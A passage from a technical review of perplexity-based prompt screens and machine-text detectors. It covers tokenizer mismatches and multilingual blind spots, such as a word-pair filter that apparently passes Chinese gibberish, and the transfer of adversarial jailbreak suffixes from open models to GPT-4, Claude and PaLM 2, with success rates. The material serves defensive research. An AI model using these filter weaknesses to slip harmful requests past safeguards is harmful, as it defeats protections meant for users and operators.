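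Whether a given increase matters depends on how much effort attackers are willing to make. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this into a calculation:

$$R=a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time people put into an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards use up some of the attacker's time, which lowers p(t). Clymer and colleagues count an effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. With the hardware assumed above, self-scoring adds less than eight minutes of processor time per request, or about 13 hours for 100 requests, and most of that time needs no attention from the attacker. If one attack string works for many requests, the attacker spends this time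 only once. An eight-minute delay might well discourage someone who is merely curious, but such people account for little of the harm in this calculation.

A better experiment would measure attack success at increasing amounts of computation, until more computation stopped helping. If success against self-scoring eventually matched success against the table, self-scoring would only delay attacks, and the calculation above could put a value on that delay. If success leveled off lower, self-scoring would offer protection beyond delay that Boreiko and colleagues' test missed. They report one success rate per filter, from 50 requests and one protected model released in 2023, which isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

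A test of how much secrecy helps would use attackers who know that a surprisal filter is in place but not which model computes the scores. If they succeed nearly as often as attackers who know everything, secrecy adds little protection. If they mostly fail, Jain and colleagues are right about deployed systems, even if Boreiko and colleagues are right about Llama 2.

Both tests would still leave out attackers who never produce gibberish. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, a second language model plays the attacker, reading each reply and revising its request in ordinary conversation. It needs no access to the protected model's parameters, and a surprisal filter probably makes its task almost no harder. Pratap and colleagues describe the filter's failure to flag fluent jailbreaks as a failure of deployment rather than design,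 since the filter still works against the attacks it was built for. But attackers can choose the easiest method that works, so making gibberish attacks harder protects a chatbot only if something else makes fluent attacks harder too.

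## When the screen splits text differently from the protected model

NVIDIA's filter splits every prompt with GPT-2's tokenizer, and Boreiko and colleagues' word-pair table uses Llama 2's, no matter which chatbot will answer. The protected model may split the same prompt into half or twice as many tokens, which changes the perplexity even if the text's probability stays the same. The effect is small for English prose, but it can make a screen useless in some other languages.

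### One sentence, two perplexities

Let T(x) be the total surprisal of a text, n its number of tokens and b its length in bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and most Chinese characters take three. The log-perplexity is T/n, so

$$\frac{T(x)}{b}=\frac{n}{b}\times L(x)$$

Surprisal per byte is the log-perplexity times the number of tokens per byte. Dividing by log 2 converts this from nats to bits per byte, the usual unit in research. Using tokens per character instead of tokens per byte gives surprisal per character.

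The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (2023) shows how two tokenizers split a 28-character Chinese sentence about artificial intelligence. The tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA models splits it into 35 tokens, and one adapted to Chinese splits it into 16. Suppose that two models, one with each tokenizer, both give the sentence a total surprisal of 70 nats (an invented figure).

| | LLaMA tokenizer | Chinese tokenizer |
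|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | 70 nats | 70 nats |
| Tokens | 35 | 16 |
| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | 2.00 | 4.38 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 79 |
| Surprisal per character | 2.50 nats | 2.50 nats |
| Bits per byte | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If two scorers give a sentence the same probability but split it into different numbers of tokens, a perplexity limit of 50 can pass the sentence with one scorer and block it with the other.

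For this sentence, an operator could convert a log-perplexity cut-off by multiplying it by 35/16, or about 2.2, but other texts need other factors. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five tokenizers. Their token counts differed by less than 10% on English, but on Chinese, LLaMA's tokenizer produced 2.4 times as many tokens as the one that produced the fewest. A service with users in both languages therefore cannot convert its cut-off with a single factor.

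A cut-off per byte avoids this problem within one language. But *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that it doesn't put different languages on the same scale, because the same content can take more bytes in one script than in another.

Bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, using untrained models that give every token equal probability. Such a model's perplexity equals its vocabulary size, so the smallest vocabulary scores best. On bits per byte, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best on English web text. A tokenizer's vocabulary already contains common strings, which gives some models an advantage before any training. A converted cut-off is therefore a starting point that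 an operator still needs to check against ordinary prompts.

A smaller inaccuracy also makes the measured total slightly too high. A model spreads its probability over every way of splitting a text, but the scorer counts only the split that the tokenizer chose, as *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) explains.

### How much text a window covers

Li and colleagues' measurements imply that a ten-token window can cover a long phrase or only a few characters, which is a further problem for a windowed screen.

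| Characters in ten tokens | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (32,000 tokens) | 38 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Baichuan 2 (125,696 tokens) | 41 | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| Index (65,029 tokens) | 37 | 15 | 16 | 17 |

A Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter, which offsets some of the difference between languages, but not the difference between 7 and 16 characters of the same Chinese text. An operator who replaces one scorer with another and keeps the ten-token window more than doubles the amount of text it covers for Chinese users and barely changes it for English users.

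Gibberish also changes length when a different tokenizer splits it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) took random token sequences from the vocabulary of DeBERTa, an older language model, and split them again with the tokenizer of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Twenty tokens became about 35. If a 20-token attack string with a total surprisal of 200 nats grew the same way and kept the same total, its average would fall from 10 nats per token to 5.7. English prose would probably keep most of its average, so the gap between attacks and ordinary prompts would narrow. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens would avoid this problem.

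That measurement used random tokens rather than real attack strings, so the size of the effect on a screen is uncertain. The effect can't always be serious, because GPT-2 gave high perplexities to all of Alon and Kamfonas's working suffixes even though they came from a model with a different tokenizer.

### Low perplexity in an unfamiliar language

*Apples to Apples?* tests GPT-2, a mostly English model, on the same sentences in four languages. The token counts below follow from the paper's other figures.

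| Language | Perplexity | Total surprisal per sentence | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 nats | about 25 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 nats | about 80 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 nats | about 100 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 nats | about 110 |

Measured by total loss over the text, GPT-2 predicts English best by a wide margin and Russian worst. Perplexity, which is based on the average loss per token, reverses that ranking. GPT-2's tokenizer breaks Russian into very small pieces, often parts of a single letter. After the first part of a letter, few continuations are possible, so many of the tokens are easy to predict, which lowers the average.

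NVIDIA's warning about false alarms on non-English text applies to both of its rules, but ordinary Russian prompts would probably be flagged mostly for looking too fluent. They should rarely come near the perplexity limit of 1,845.65. The other rule, for long, fluent text, flags a prompt if its length divided by its perplexity exceeds 89.79. With the perplexities above, and with length in characters, a Russian prompt would exceed that threshold at about 850 characters and an English one at about 4,500. Both figures are rough, since longer prompts usually have lower perplexity.

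GPT-2's results reflect both its tokenizer and its training text. A second experiment in *Apples to Apples?* comes closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect. It used 50 small models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. Each model was trained on its language's version of the same parallel text. Perplexity fell as the token count rose, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The tokenizer can therefore change perplexity a lot even when every model has learned from the same content.

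### The word-pair filter outside English

Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, none containing attack strings, into 12 languages and ran them through their word-pair filter. The filter is meant to catch unnatural text, so each rejection misclassified natural text as unnatural, even though the request was harmful.

| Latin script | Rejected | Other scripts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
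| English (original) | 0.3% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| Turkish | 17.3% | Korean | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| German | 29.0% | Russian | 1.0% |
| French | 37.7% | | |
| Czech | 51.7% | | |
| Polish | 52.3% | | |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | | |
| Finnish | 68.7% | | |

Boreiko and colleagues group the languages by morphology, or how much grammar their word forms carry. The six harder languages average 41.8% and the six simpler ones 15.5%. The researchers treat low rates as success and conclude that the filter generalizes well on average.

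Script fits the rejection rates better than morphology does. Apart from English, every language in Latin script has a rejection rate of at least 17%, and no language in another script exceeds 1%. Russian is in the harder group but has almost no rejections. Korean is in the simpler group, although *Apples to Apples?* classes it as agglutinative (building words from strings of endings), like Finnish and Turkish. Morphology may still matter within the Latin script, where the four languages with the highest rates are all in the harder group.

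The filter counted its word pairs in a text collection that is officially English-only, though it contains some text in other languages. Neither a shortage of training text nor splitting into many tokens explains the rejections on its own. If the shortage were enough, Chinese and Korean should have done about as badly as Finnish. If the splitting were enough, Chinese should have done worst, because LLaMA's tokenizer uses more than five times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English.

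Finnish probably scores high because it has little training text and its words break into fragments that also occur in English. In the table, for a given pair count, a pair becomes less probable as its first token becomes more common. Suppose, with invented counts, that a Finnish fragment occurs a billion times, nearly always in English, and its Finnish continuation follows it 1,000 times. The surprisal of the pair is 13.8 nats, well above the cut-off of 10.55. A Russian fragment hardly ever occurs in English text. If it occurs only a million times and its continuation also follows 1,000 times, the surprisal is 6.9 nats. Both languages have equally little training text in this example, but English usage raises only the Finnish fragment's count.

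This explanation doesn't account for Turkish, which has the lowest rate of the translated languages in Latin script. Properly separating the effect of the text from that of the tokenizer would require two more tables, one built from the same text with another tokenizer and one built from multilingual text with the same tokenizer. Boreiko and colleagues recommend more balanced text and tokenizers suited to each language.

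### What zero rejections in Chinese mean

The filter rejected none of the 300 requests, so its true false-alarm rate for Chinese requests of this kind is probably below 1%. That would be excellent if the filter also rejected Chinese gibberish, but the translation test didn't include any. There are two reasons to doubt that the filter would reject it.

Add-one smoothing makes all 32,000 possible next tokens equally likely after a token that never occurs in the training text. A text made entirely of such tokens therefore has a perplexity of 32,000, below the cut-off of 38,276, so the filter would pass any text in a script it had no counts for, whether or not the text made sense. Chinese is unlikely to be such an extreme case, since a trillion tokens of web pages and code must contain a fair amount of it.

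The other reason, which applies more directly to Chinese, is that Llama 2's tokenizer splits most Chinese characters into three separate bytes. Its vocabulary has only a little over 600 Chinese tokens, according to *Ziya2* (2023). *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2025) found that bytes made up 48.8% of Llama 2's tokens in a set of English–Chinese translations, and that a few opening bytes recur constantly. The bytes that follow can take only 64 values, so guessing evenly among them gives a surprisal of 4.2 nats, far below the cut-off. Randomly chosen Chinese characters would be encoded by the same rules, so the filter would probably pass many of them too.

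The zero rejection rate therefore seems more likely to reflect an inability to detect abnormal Chinese text than accuracy, though rejection rates alone can't confirm this. An operator could check without attack prompts by shuffling the characters in ordinary Chinese messages. If the shuffled messages also pass, the filter offers no protection in Chinese.

Newer tokenizers should have less of this problem. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined three tokenizers, including Qwen3.8's, and found that they use these bytes only for characters missing from the vocabulary. In Chinese, most of those characters are rare.

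### Counting characters per token

A tokenizer can also screen prompts on its own, without a language model or pair counts. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses one to detect text disguised with a simple encoding. Such text is a risk because the screen can misread a disguised request, and let it through, when the protected model still understands it.

Most tokenizers build their vocabularies by repeatedly merging pairs of symbols that often occur together, so common words become single tokens. Encoded text contains few common strings, so it breaks into short pieces. The filter flags a prompt if it averages too few characters per token. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 GPT-4o tokens in plain English and 294 when encoded, so the average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

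Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public collections and on five encoded versions of each prompt, about 120,000 texts in all. They chose a separate cut-off for each of four tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Cut-off (characters per token) | Accuracy | False-alarm rate, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
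| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from their accuracy for each encoding. Each of those tests used equal numbers of ordinary and encoded texts, so an accuracy of 99.6% means that at most 0.8% of the ordinary texts were misclassified. The overall accuracy is less informative because encoded texts outnumber ordinary ones five to one, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 84%.

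The choice of tokenizer matters little here. The cut-offs differ by less than 10%, whereas those for the word-pair filter and Llama 2's own perplexity differed nearly eightfold. The false-alarm rates may differ threefold, but all are low.

They could be higher on other kinds of prompts. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* reports that single-byte tokens make up 18% of English web text with Qwen3.8's tokenizer, but 31% of code and 36% of mathematics, partly because Qwen splits numbers into single digits. A prompt full of numbers could easily fall below the cut-off.

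The filter also fails on ordinary Chinese and Arabic. Even the most efficient tokenizer in Li and colleagues' comparison averages only 1.6 characters per token on Chinese, so a cut-off near 2.7 would flag almost every Chinese prompt. (The word-pair filter has the opposite problem and flags none.) To fix this, Zychlinski and Kainan split the prompt again with GPT-2's tokenizer, turn each token back into text separately and add up the lengths. The sum equals the prompt's length for English but exceeds it for Chinese, because GPT-2's tokenizer often splits one character into several tokens, each of which becomes at least one character when turned back into text. This identifies the script, so the filter can exempt such prompts, but it doesn't detect encoded Chinese. Zychlinski and Kainan left that problem aside for lack of evidence that such attacks work.

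They also compared the filter with perplexity from three small models of 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded from ordinary prompts, but perplexity and characters per token together did. The conversion between tokenizers suggests why:

$$\text{surprisal per character}=\frac{\text{log-perplexity}}{\text{characters per token}}$$

Encoded text breaks into many short tokens, which can keep its perplexity low, as happens when GPT-2 scores Russian text. Dividing by the number of characters per token accounts for how many tokens the text needed, which is lost when perplexity is averaged over tokens.

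Zychlinski and Kainan did not test the filter on adversarial suffixes. A search that picks whole tokens from the source model's vocabulary may well produce a suffix with a normal number of characters per token under that model's tokenizer. Another tokenizer would probably break the suffix into shorter pieces, so the filter could work better with a tokenizer that differs from the source model's.

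## Stand-in scoring models in the detection of machine-written text

Teachers, editors and social networks sometimes want to know whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Many detectors use the same surprisals as a prompt screen, but flag text whose surprisal is too low instead of too high, because language models tend to produce words to which other language models also assign high probability. The scoring model is usually a stand-in, since the person checking the text seldom knows which model might have written it. There is no protected model in this case, so the mismatch is between the scoring model and the model that wrote the text.

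### Twenty-three scorers and sixteen writers

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) systematically compared stand-in scoring models. The figures below come from the published version, *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2024), which added GPT-4 as a generating model. It covers 23 scoring models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, and 16 generating models. Each generating model received the first 20 tokens of a human passage, from Wikipedia or a collection of stories, and continued it. Each test mixed 300 human passages with 300 continuations.

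The main score was curvature, which Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, had introduced for detecting a model's text with that same model. Another program replaces a few words of the passage x to make k variants, and the detector computes

$$d(x)=\log Q(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log Q(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where Q is the scorer and the x̃ᵢ are the variants. Machine-written text tends to lie near a local peak of probability, so most changes make it less likely. Changes to human text make less difference. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tried plain log-likelihood, the average log-probability per token. The table gives the AUROC for two scorers from Meta's OPT family.

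| Writer | Curvature, OPT-125M | Curvature, OPT-6.7B | Log-likelihood, OPT-125M | Log-likelihood, OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.90 | 0.93 (own text) | 0.88 | 0.88 (own text) |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| OPT-350M | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| OPT-125M | 1.00 (own text) | 0.33 | 0.99 (own text) | 0.40 |

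Averaged over all 16 models that wrote the text, curvature gave 0.92 with OPT-125M as the scorer and 0.54 with OPT-6.7B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. But using a different model as the scorer was never an advantage in itself. Thirteen of the writing models were open and could score their own text, and each did so better than any stand-in. OPT-125M was 0.04 behind them on average and always within 0.09. A small stand-in was therefore the best choice when the writing model was unknown.

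Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the advantage of small scoring models to the probabilities they give human and machine text. A large model predicts human writing well, so machine text has less room to look more predictable. It also gives lower probability to text from models smaller than itself. A small model predicts human writing badly but still gives high probability to text from models its own size or larger.

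The identity for mean surprisal leads to a similar account. Write B for human text and W for the writer's text. Human text scores higher on average by

$$\big[H(B)-H(W)\big]+\big[D(B\,\|\,Q)-D(W\,\|\,Q)\big]$$

If the writer samples directly from its own probabilities and also does the scoring, D(W‖Q) is zero, the lowest possible value. That gives the writer a real advantage as a scorer. A stand-in can make up for some of this by predicting human text badly, which raises D(B‖Q), as long as it doesn't predict the machine text just as badly. (The identity applies to log-likelihood and only loosely to curvature.)

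Training had a similar effect to size. The AUROC of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on ChatGPT's text was 0.75 after 1,000 training steps and 0.52 after all 143,000. For the 70-million-parameter version, it was 0.75 at both points.

But the averages depend heavily on which models generated the text. With log-likelihood, the two OPT scorers do equally well on text from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and the large one does much worse only on text from smaller models. Eleven of the 16 models that generated the text have fewer than three billion parameters, and few people would use them today. With curvature, the small scorer is still clearly better on GPT-4's text, so its advantage also depends on how the detector uses the probabilities.

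### Newer writers

Later studies confirm that a mismatch can make detection less accurate. In *When Less is More*, Han, Xu and Cai (2026) scored text from five older open models, using either the model that wrote the text or GPT-2-XL. With GPT-2-XL, the average AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.71 for log-likelihood and from 0.99 to 0.85 for Fast-DetectGPT, which compares each token's surprisal with the surprisal the scorer expected at that position.

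Han and colleagues recovered about 60% of the loss for a simplified Fast-DetectGPT score by ignoring the half of the tokens where the scorer's prediction was most concentrated on a few candidates. This raised the AUROC with GPT-2-XL from 0.85 to 0.93. But the same step made detection worse on text from all five newer models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Even without it, GPT-2-XL reached only 0.64 on text from Claude 4 and 0.74 on text from DeepSeek-V4. A correction tuned on text from older models can therefore make detection worse on text from newer ones.

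A scorer closely related to the writer isn't necessarily a good substitute, even if it was fine-tuned on similar data. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) used Fast-DetectGPT to test seven scorers on social media posts from 12 writers. They had fine-tuned two Llama models on tweets, making one version of each with 800 examples and another with 2,000. Each of these four versions was the best scorer of its own posts, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.82. When the other version of the same model scored the posts, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.74, and in three of four cases the original Llama model did better.

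The same grid includes an exception to the advantage of self-scoring. On posts by the original Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 reached 0.86 and Llama-3-8B only 0.75. But with plain log-likelihood and a calibrated cut-off, Llama-3-8B was 93% accurate on an equal mix of its own posts and human posts, so the weakness seems to come from combining Llama-3-8B with Fast-DetectGPT.

The 2023 result on size does not hold for every method. *Variation is the Key* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each passage and compared the passage's log-perplexity before and after. Among Qwen3 scorers with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, size hardly mattered on older benchmarks, but larger scorers did clearly better on text from recent models. Model family mattered too, since Qwen3-8B consistently beat the slightly smaller DeepSeek-7B and Falcon-7B. *DetectAnyLLM* (2025) also cites earlier work, Glimpse,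 in which stronger scorers improved detection. These tests don't isolate the effect of size, because they used different methods from the 2023 grid and some of the newer text in the Qwen3 test came from another Qwen model, but they are enough to reject a general rule that smaller is better.

Text from some recent models scores as less predictable than human text when a stand-in model does the scoring. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Falcon-7B to score text from eight models, and log-likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, but 0.03 for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, because Falcon-7B nearly always gave that model's text a lower likelihood than human text. Treating the less predictable text as machine-written would detect the smaller model almost perfectly but fail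 on the larger one, so someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text can't tell which rule to use.

*DetectZoo* (2026) reports a similar failure on news text, where log-likelihood averaged 0.48 over six writers. Generation settings can also make text less predictable. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) found that repetition penalties and high temperatures, which make unlikely words more frequent, stopped Fast-DetectGPT from separating human and machine text.

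Tang and colleagues got much better results from the same scorer by changing what they measured. Their detector scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the previous token. If p and q are the two predictions, the score for the token x at position t is

$$\delta_t=\log\frac{p_t(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}-D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$$

The first term measures how much the earlier text helped to predict this token, and the second is its expected value under the scorer's predictions. The detector adds up the differences and divides the total by their expected spread. Its average AUROC over three collections of text was 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the best competing detector. However, it detected only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's text at a 5% false-alarm rate.

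### Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, changed the scorer in an otherwise identical detector. The detector works in four steps.

1. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text is a single sentence.
2. It computes the perplexity of the original and the shuffled text.
3. It combines the two perplexities in several ways, such as their sum, difference and ratio.
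4. It compares each result with distributions fitted in advance to human and machine text, and takes a majority vote.

Shuffling usually raises perplexity more for machine text than for human text. The standard scorer is GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. La Cava and Tagarelli repeated all their tests with GPT-2, a smaller model trained on a narrower range of text.

| Test | False alarms with GPT-Neo | False alarms with GPT-2 |
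|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of English text | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| News in 18 languages | 0.0% | 6.1% |

The whole increase of 0.061 came from the multilingual test. Performance also tended to fall on English text altered to avoid detection, but it fell most on the multilingual test. La Cava and Tagarelli attribute this to GPT-2's mostly English training. The tokenizer can't be the cause, because GPT-Neo uses the same one. But the multilingual test relied on distributions fitted to English news, so fitting new ones for each language might remove some of the false alarms.

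The detector kept its rank against its main competitors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars (which compares the predictions of two models), only when La Cava and Tagarelli ranked them by miss rate. On multilingual news, it had a 6.1% false-alarm rate with GPT-2, compared with 0.2% for Binoculars and 0.9% for Fast-DetectGPT. Those two detectors had few false alarms partly because they flagged so few articles, missing 82% and 58% of the machine-written ones. La Cava and Tagarelli also chose one group of settings for the fewest false alarms and another for the fewest misses, so a user may not be able to get both of the detector's best rates at once.

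### What carries over to prompt screening

The findings about which scorer is best do not apply to prompt screening, because a prompt screen looks for text that scores high, while a detector of machine-written text looks for text that scores low. The scorer's errors on ordinary human text raise that text's score, which narrows the gap in a prompt screen and widens it in a detector. A small model predicts human writing poorly, which helped in the 2023 grid but is a handicap in a prompt screen. The handicap may not be serious for gibberish suffixes, and doubling the scorer's size made almost no difference in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test of prompt screening.

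The advantage of scoring text with the model that wrote it doesn't carry over to prompt screening either. A model's own text has the lowest possible divergence under that model's probabilities, but there is no comparable reason for an attack to be especially improbable under the model it targets.

Prompt screens also need recalibrating when the stand-in changes. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, argue that a mismatch between scorer and writer makes calibration less stable. Their detector groups surprisals into levels, such as "predictable" and "highly surprising", counts how often one level follows another, and compares these counts with those from human and machine reference texts scored by the same stand-in. Anyone who changes the stand-in can rescore the references once, in advance. Operators of prompt screens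 could do the same with a stored collection of ordinary prompts and known attacks.

A suitable score may also make the cut-off more stable when the text changes. Tang and colleagues set their cut-off to give 5% false alarms on one collection, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.95% on three test sets. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test of prompt screens, cut-offs set for the same 5% target gave false-alarm rates of 12% to 17% on real users' prompts. The comparison is loose because the tasks and texts differ. Tang and colleagues also kept the same scorer throughout, so their result doesn't show that a cut-off would carry over to a different scorer.

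Language coverage matters in both tasks. An operator who tested La Cava and Tagarelli's replacement only on ordinary English would have seen no change in false alarms. A prompt screen likewise needs to be tested on both ordinary messages and abnormal text in every language that users write. The word-pair filter rejected nothing in Chinese, so a test on ordinary Chinese messages alone would not have revealed its failure.

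Prompt screening would also benefit from a full grid like the one from 2023, with separate results for each attack program and source model. OPT-6.7B looks like an excellent detector when tested only on its own text, with an AUROC of 0.93. The other rows of the 2023 grid show how badly it does with unknown writers, but also that its log-likelihood works as well as a small model's on GPT-4's text.

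Screening prompts overlaps with detecting machine-written text when a language model writes a fluent jailbreak. A detector of machine-written text might flag such a prompt when an ordinary surprisal screen would miss it. It would also flag innocent requests that a chatbot had drafted or translated, so it could be at most one signal among several. None of these studies tested detectors for this use.

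## Whether an attack built on one model works on another

An attack prompt does harm only if it works on the protected model, and a surprisal screen stops it only if the scoring model assigns it high surprisal. When the two models differ, attack prompts fall into four groups: those that meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Looks odd to the scorer | Looks ordinary to the scorer |
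|---|---|---|
| Works on the protected model | The screen stops a real attack. The operator pays for a closer check. | The screen misses a real attack. The operator pays with a harmful answer. |
| Fails on the protected model | The screen stops a prompt that would have done no harm. The operator still pays for a closer check, but may learn that someone is attempting attacks. | The prompt passes and gets a refusal or a useless reply. The operator pays for one ordinary reply. |

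A screen's detection rate counts the attack prompts it flags, whether or not they work on the protected model. Suppose a screen flags 900 of 1,000 attack prompts, and 100 of the 1,000 work on the protected model. If the screen catches working and failing attacks equally often, 10 working attacks get through. But the 100 prompts it misses could include all of the working attacks or none of them, so a 90% detection rate could mean anywhere from 0 to 100 harmful answers.

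Many of the attacks in published tests would have done no harm. Jain and colleagues' suffixes, for instance, seldom worked on ChatGLM or MPT, although both models assigned them very low probability.

The table's rows are also less clear-cut than they appear, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt and scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1. A test that samples one reply per prompt will therefore count some dangerous prompts as failed attacks.

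### Transfer to closed models, and its limits

The belief that suffixes carry over from open to closed models goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues built two suffixes on a pair of Vicuna models and a third on the same pair plus two Guanaco models. They added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests they had not used in the search. The table gives the attack success rates on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

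| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row has the highest rates because it counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes works. The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for the two GPT models, 87.9% and 53.6%. The PaLM 2 rates are also generous because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies from that model and counted a success if any of them complied. Results also depended heavily on the suffix. The one built with Guanaco did far better on Claude 1 than the Vicuna suffixes did, but slightly worse on GPT-4. Of the open models not used in the search, several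 complied almost every time, but ChatGLM-6B complied much less often.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, examined how reliable this transfer is. They built three suffixes on each of three combinations of source models from the earlier work: Vicuna-7B alone, two Vicuna models, and two Vicuna models with two Guanaco models. They then tested the suffixes on 13 open models and measured how much each one raised the share of harmful replies.

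Six of the 13 models had been through preference training, in which a model learns which replies to favor from judgments made by people or other models. The suffixes did very poorly on these six. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-beta, which means that none of the suffixes helped, because Meade and colleagues counted any decrease as zero. There was some transfer to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, which had no preference training, but OpenChat-3.5-7B was resistant even though it had none either.

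Meade and colleagues built suffixes on nine combinations of the preference-trained models themselves, but none of the suffixes worked on a Llama 2 model that wasn't used to build them. Suffixes did not even carry over between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

That last result is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. The suffixes built on Llama-2-13B raised the rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on Llama-2-13B itself, and two of the three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models together obtained no harmful replies from either. A suffix that fails on the model it was built on can't be used to test whether successful attacks transfer. The result mainly shows that these models were hard to attack within the 24 hours allowed for each search.

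Meade and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. Their requests were more varied, and they tested more preference-trained open models. They also averaged results over suffixes, whereas Zou and colleagues' highest rates are based on the best result for each request. Those highest rates are more relevant to an operator whose attackers can try several suffixes.

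The two studies also judged replies differently. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard to detect harmful content instead of the earlier method of matching phrases in the reply. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models, shows how much the judging method can change the results. Gemma 3 did not refuse 44% to 46% of the attacks developed on other generations, but it gave a harmful reply to only 4.5% to 6.7%. An earlier version of the study reported the larger figures as the transfer rates.

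Zou and colleagues showed that some suffixes transfer between models, but Meade and colleagues found that a given search often fails to find one. An operator can't use either result to reliably predict how often attacks will transfer between a new pair of models.

### Predictors of suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. They tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 trials per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests on a single model. They tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 and Qwen, trying each model's suffixes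 on the other.

Three of the properties depend on what earlier researchers had called the refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Averaging the activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones gives the direction

$$v=\bar a_{\text{harmful}}-\bar a_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting v makes it refuse harmful ones less often. Let a be the activations for a request, and a′ the activations for the same request with a suffix. Ball and colleagues measured

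$$\text{refusal connectivity}=a\cdot v,\qquad \text{push}=(a-a')\cdot v$$

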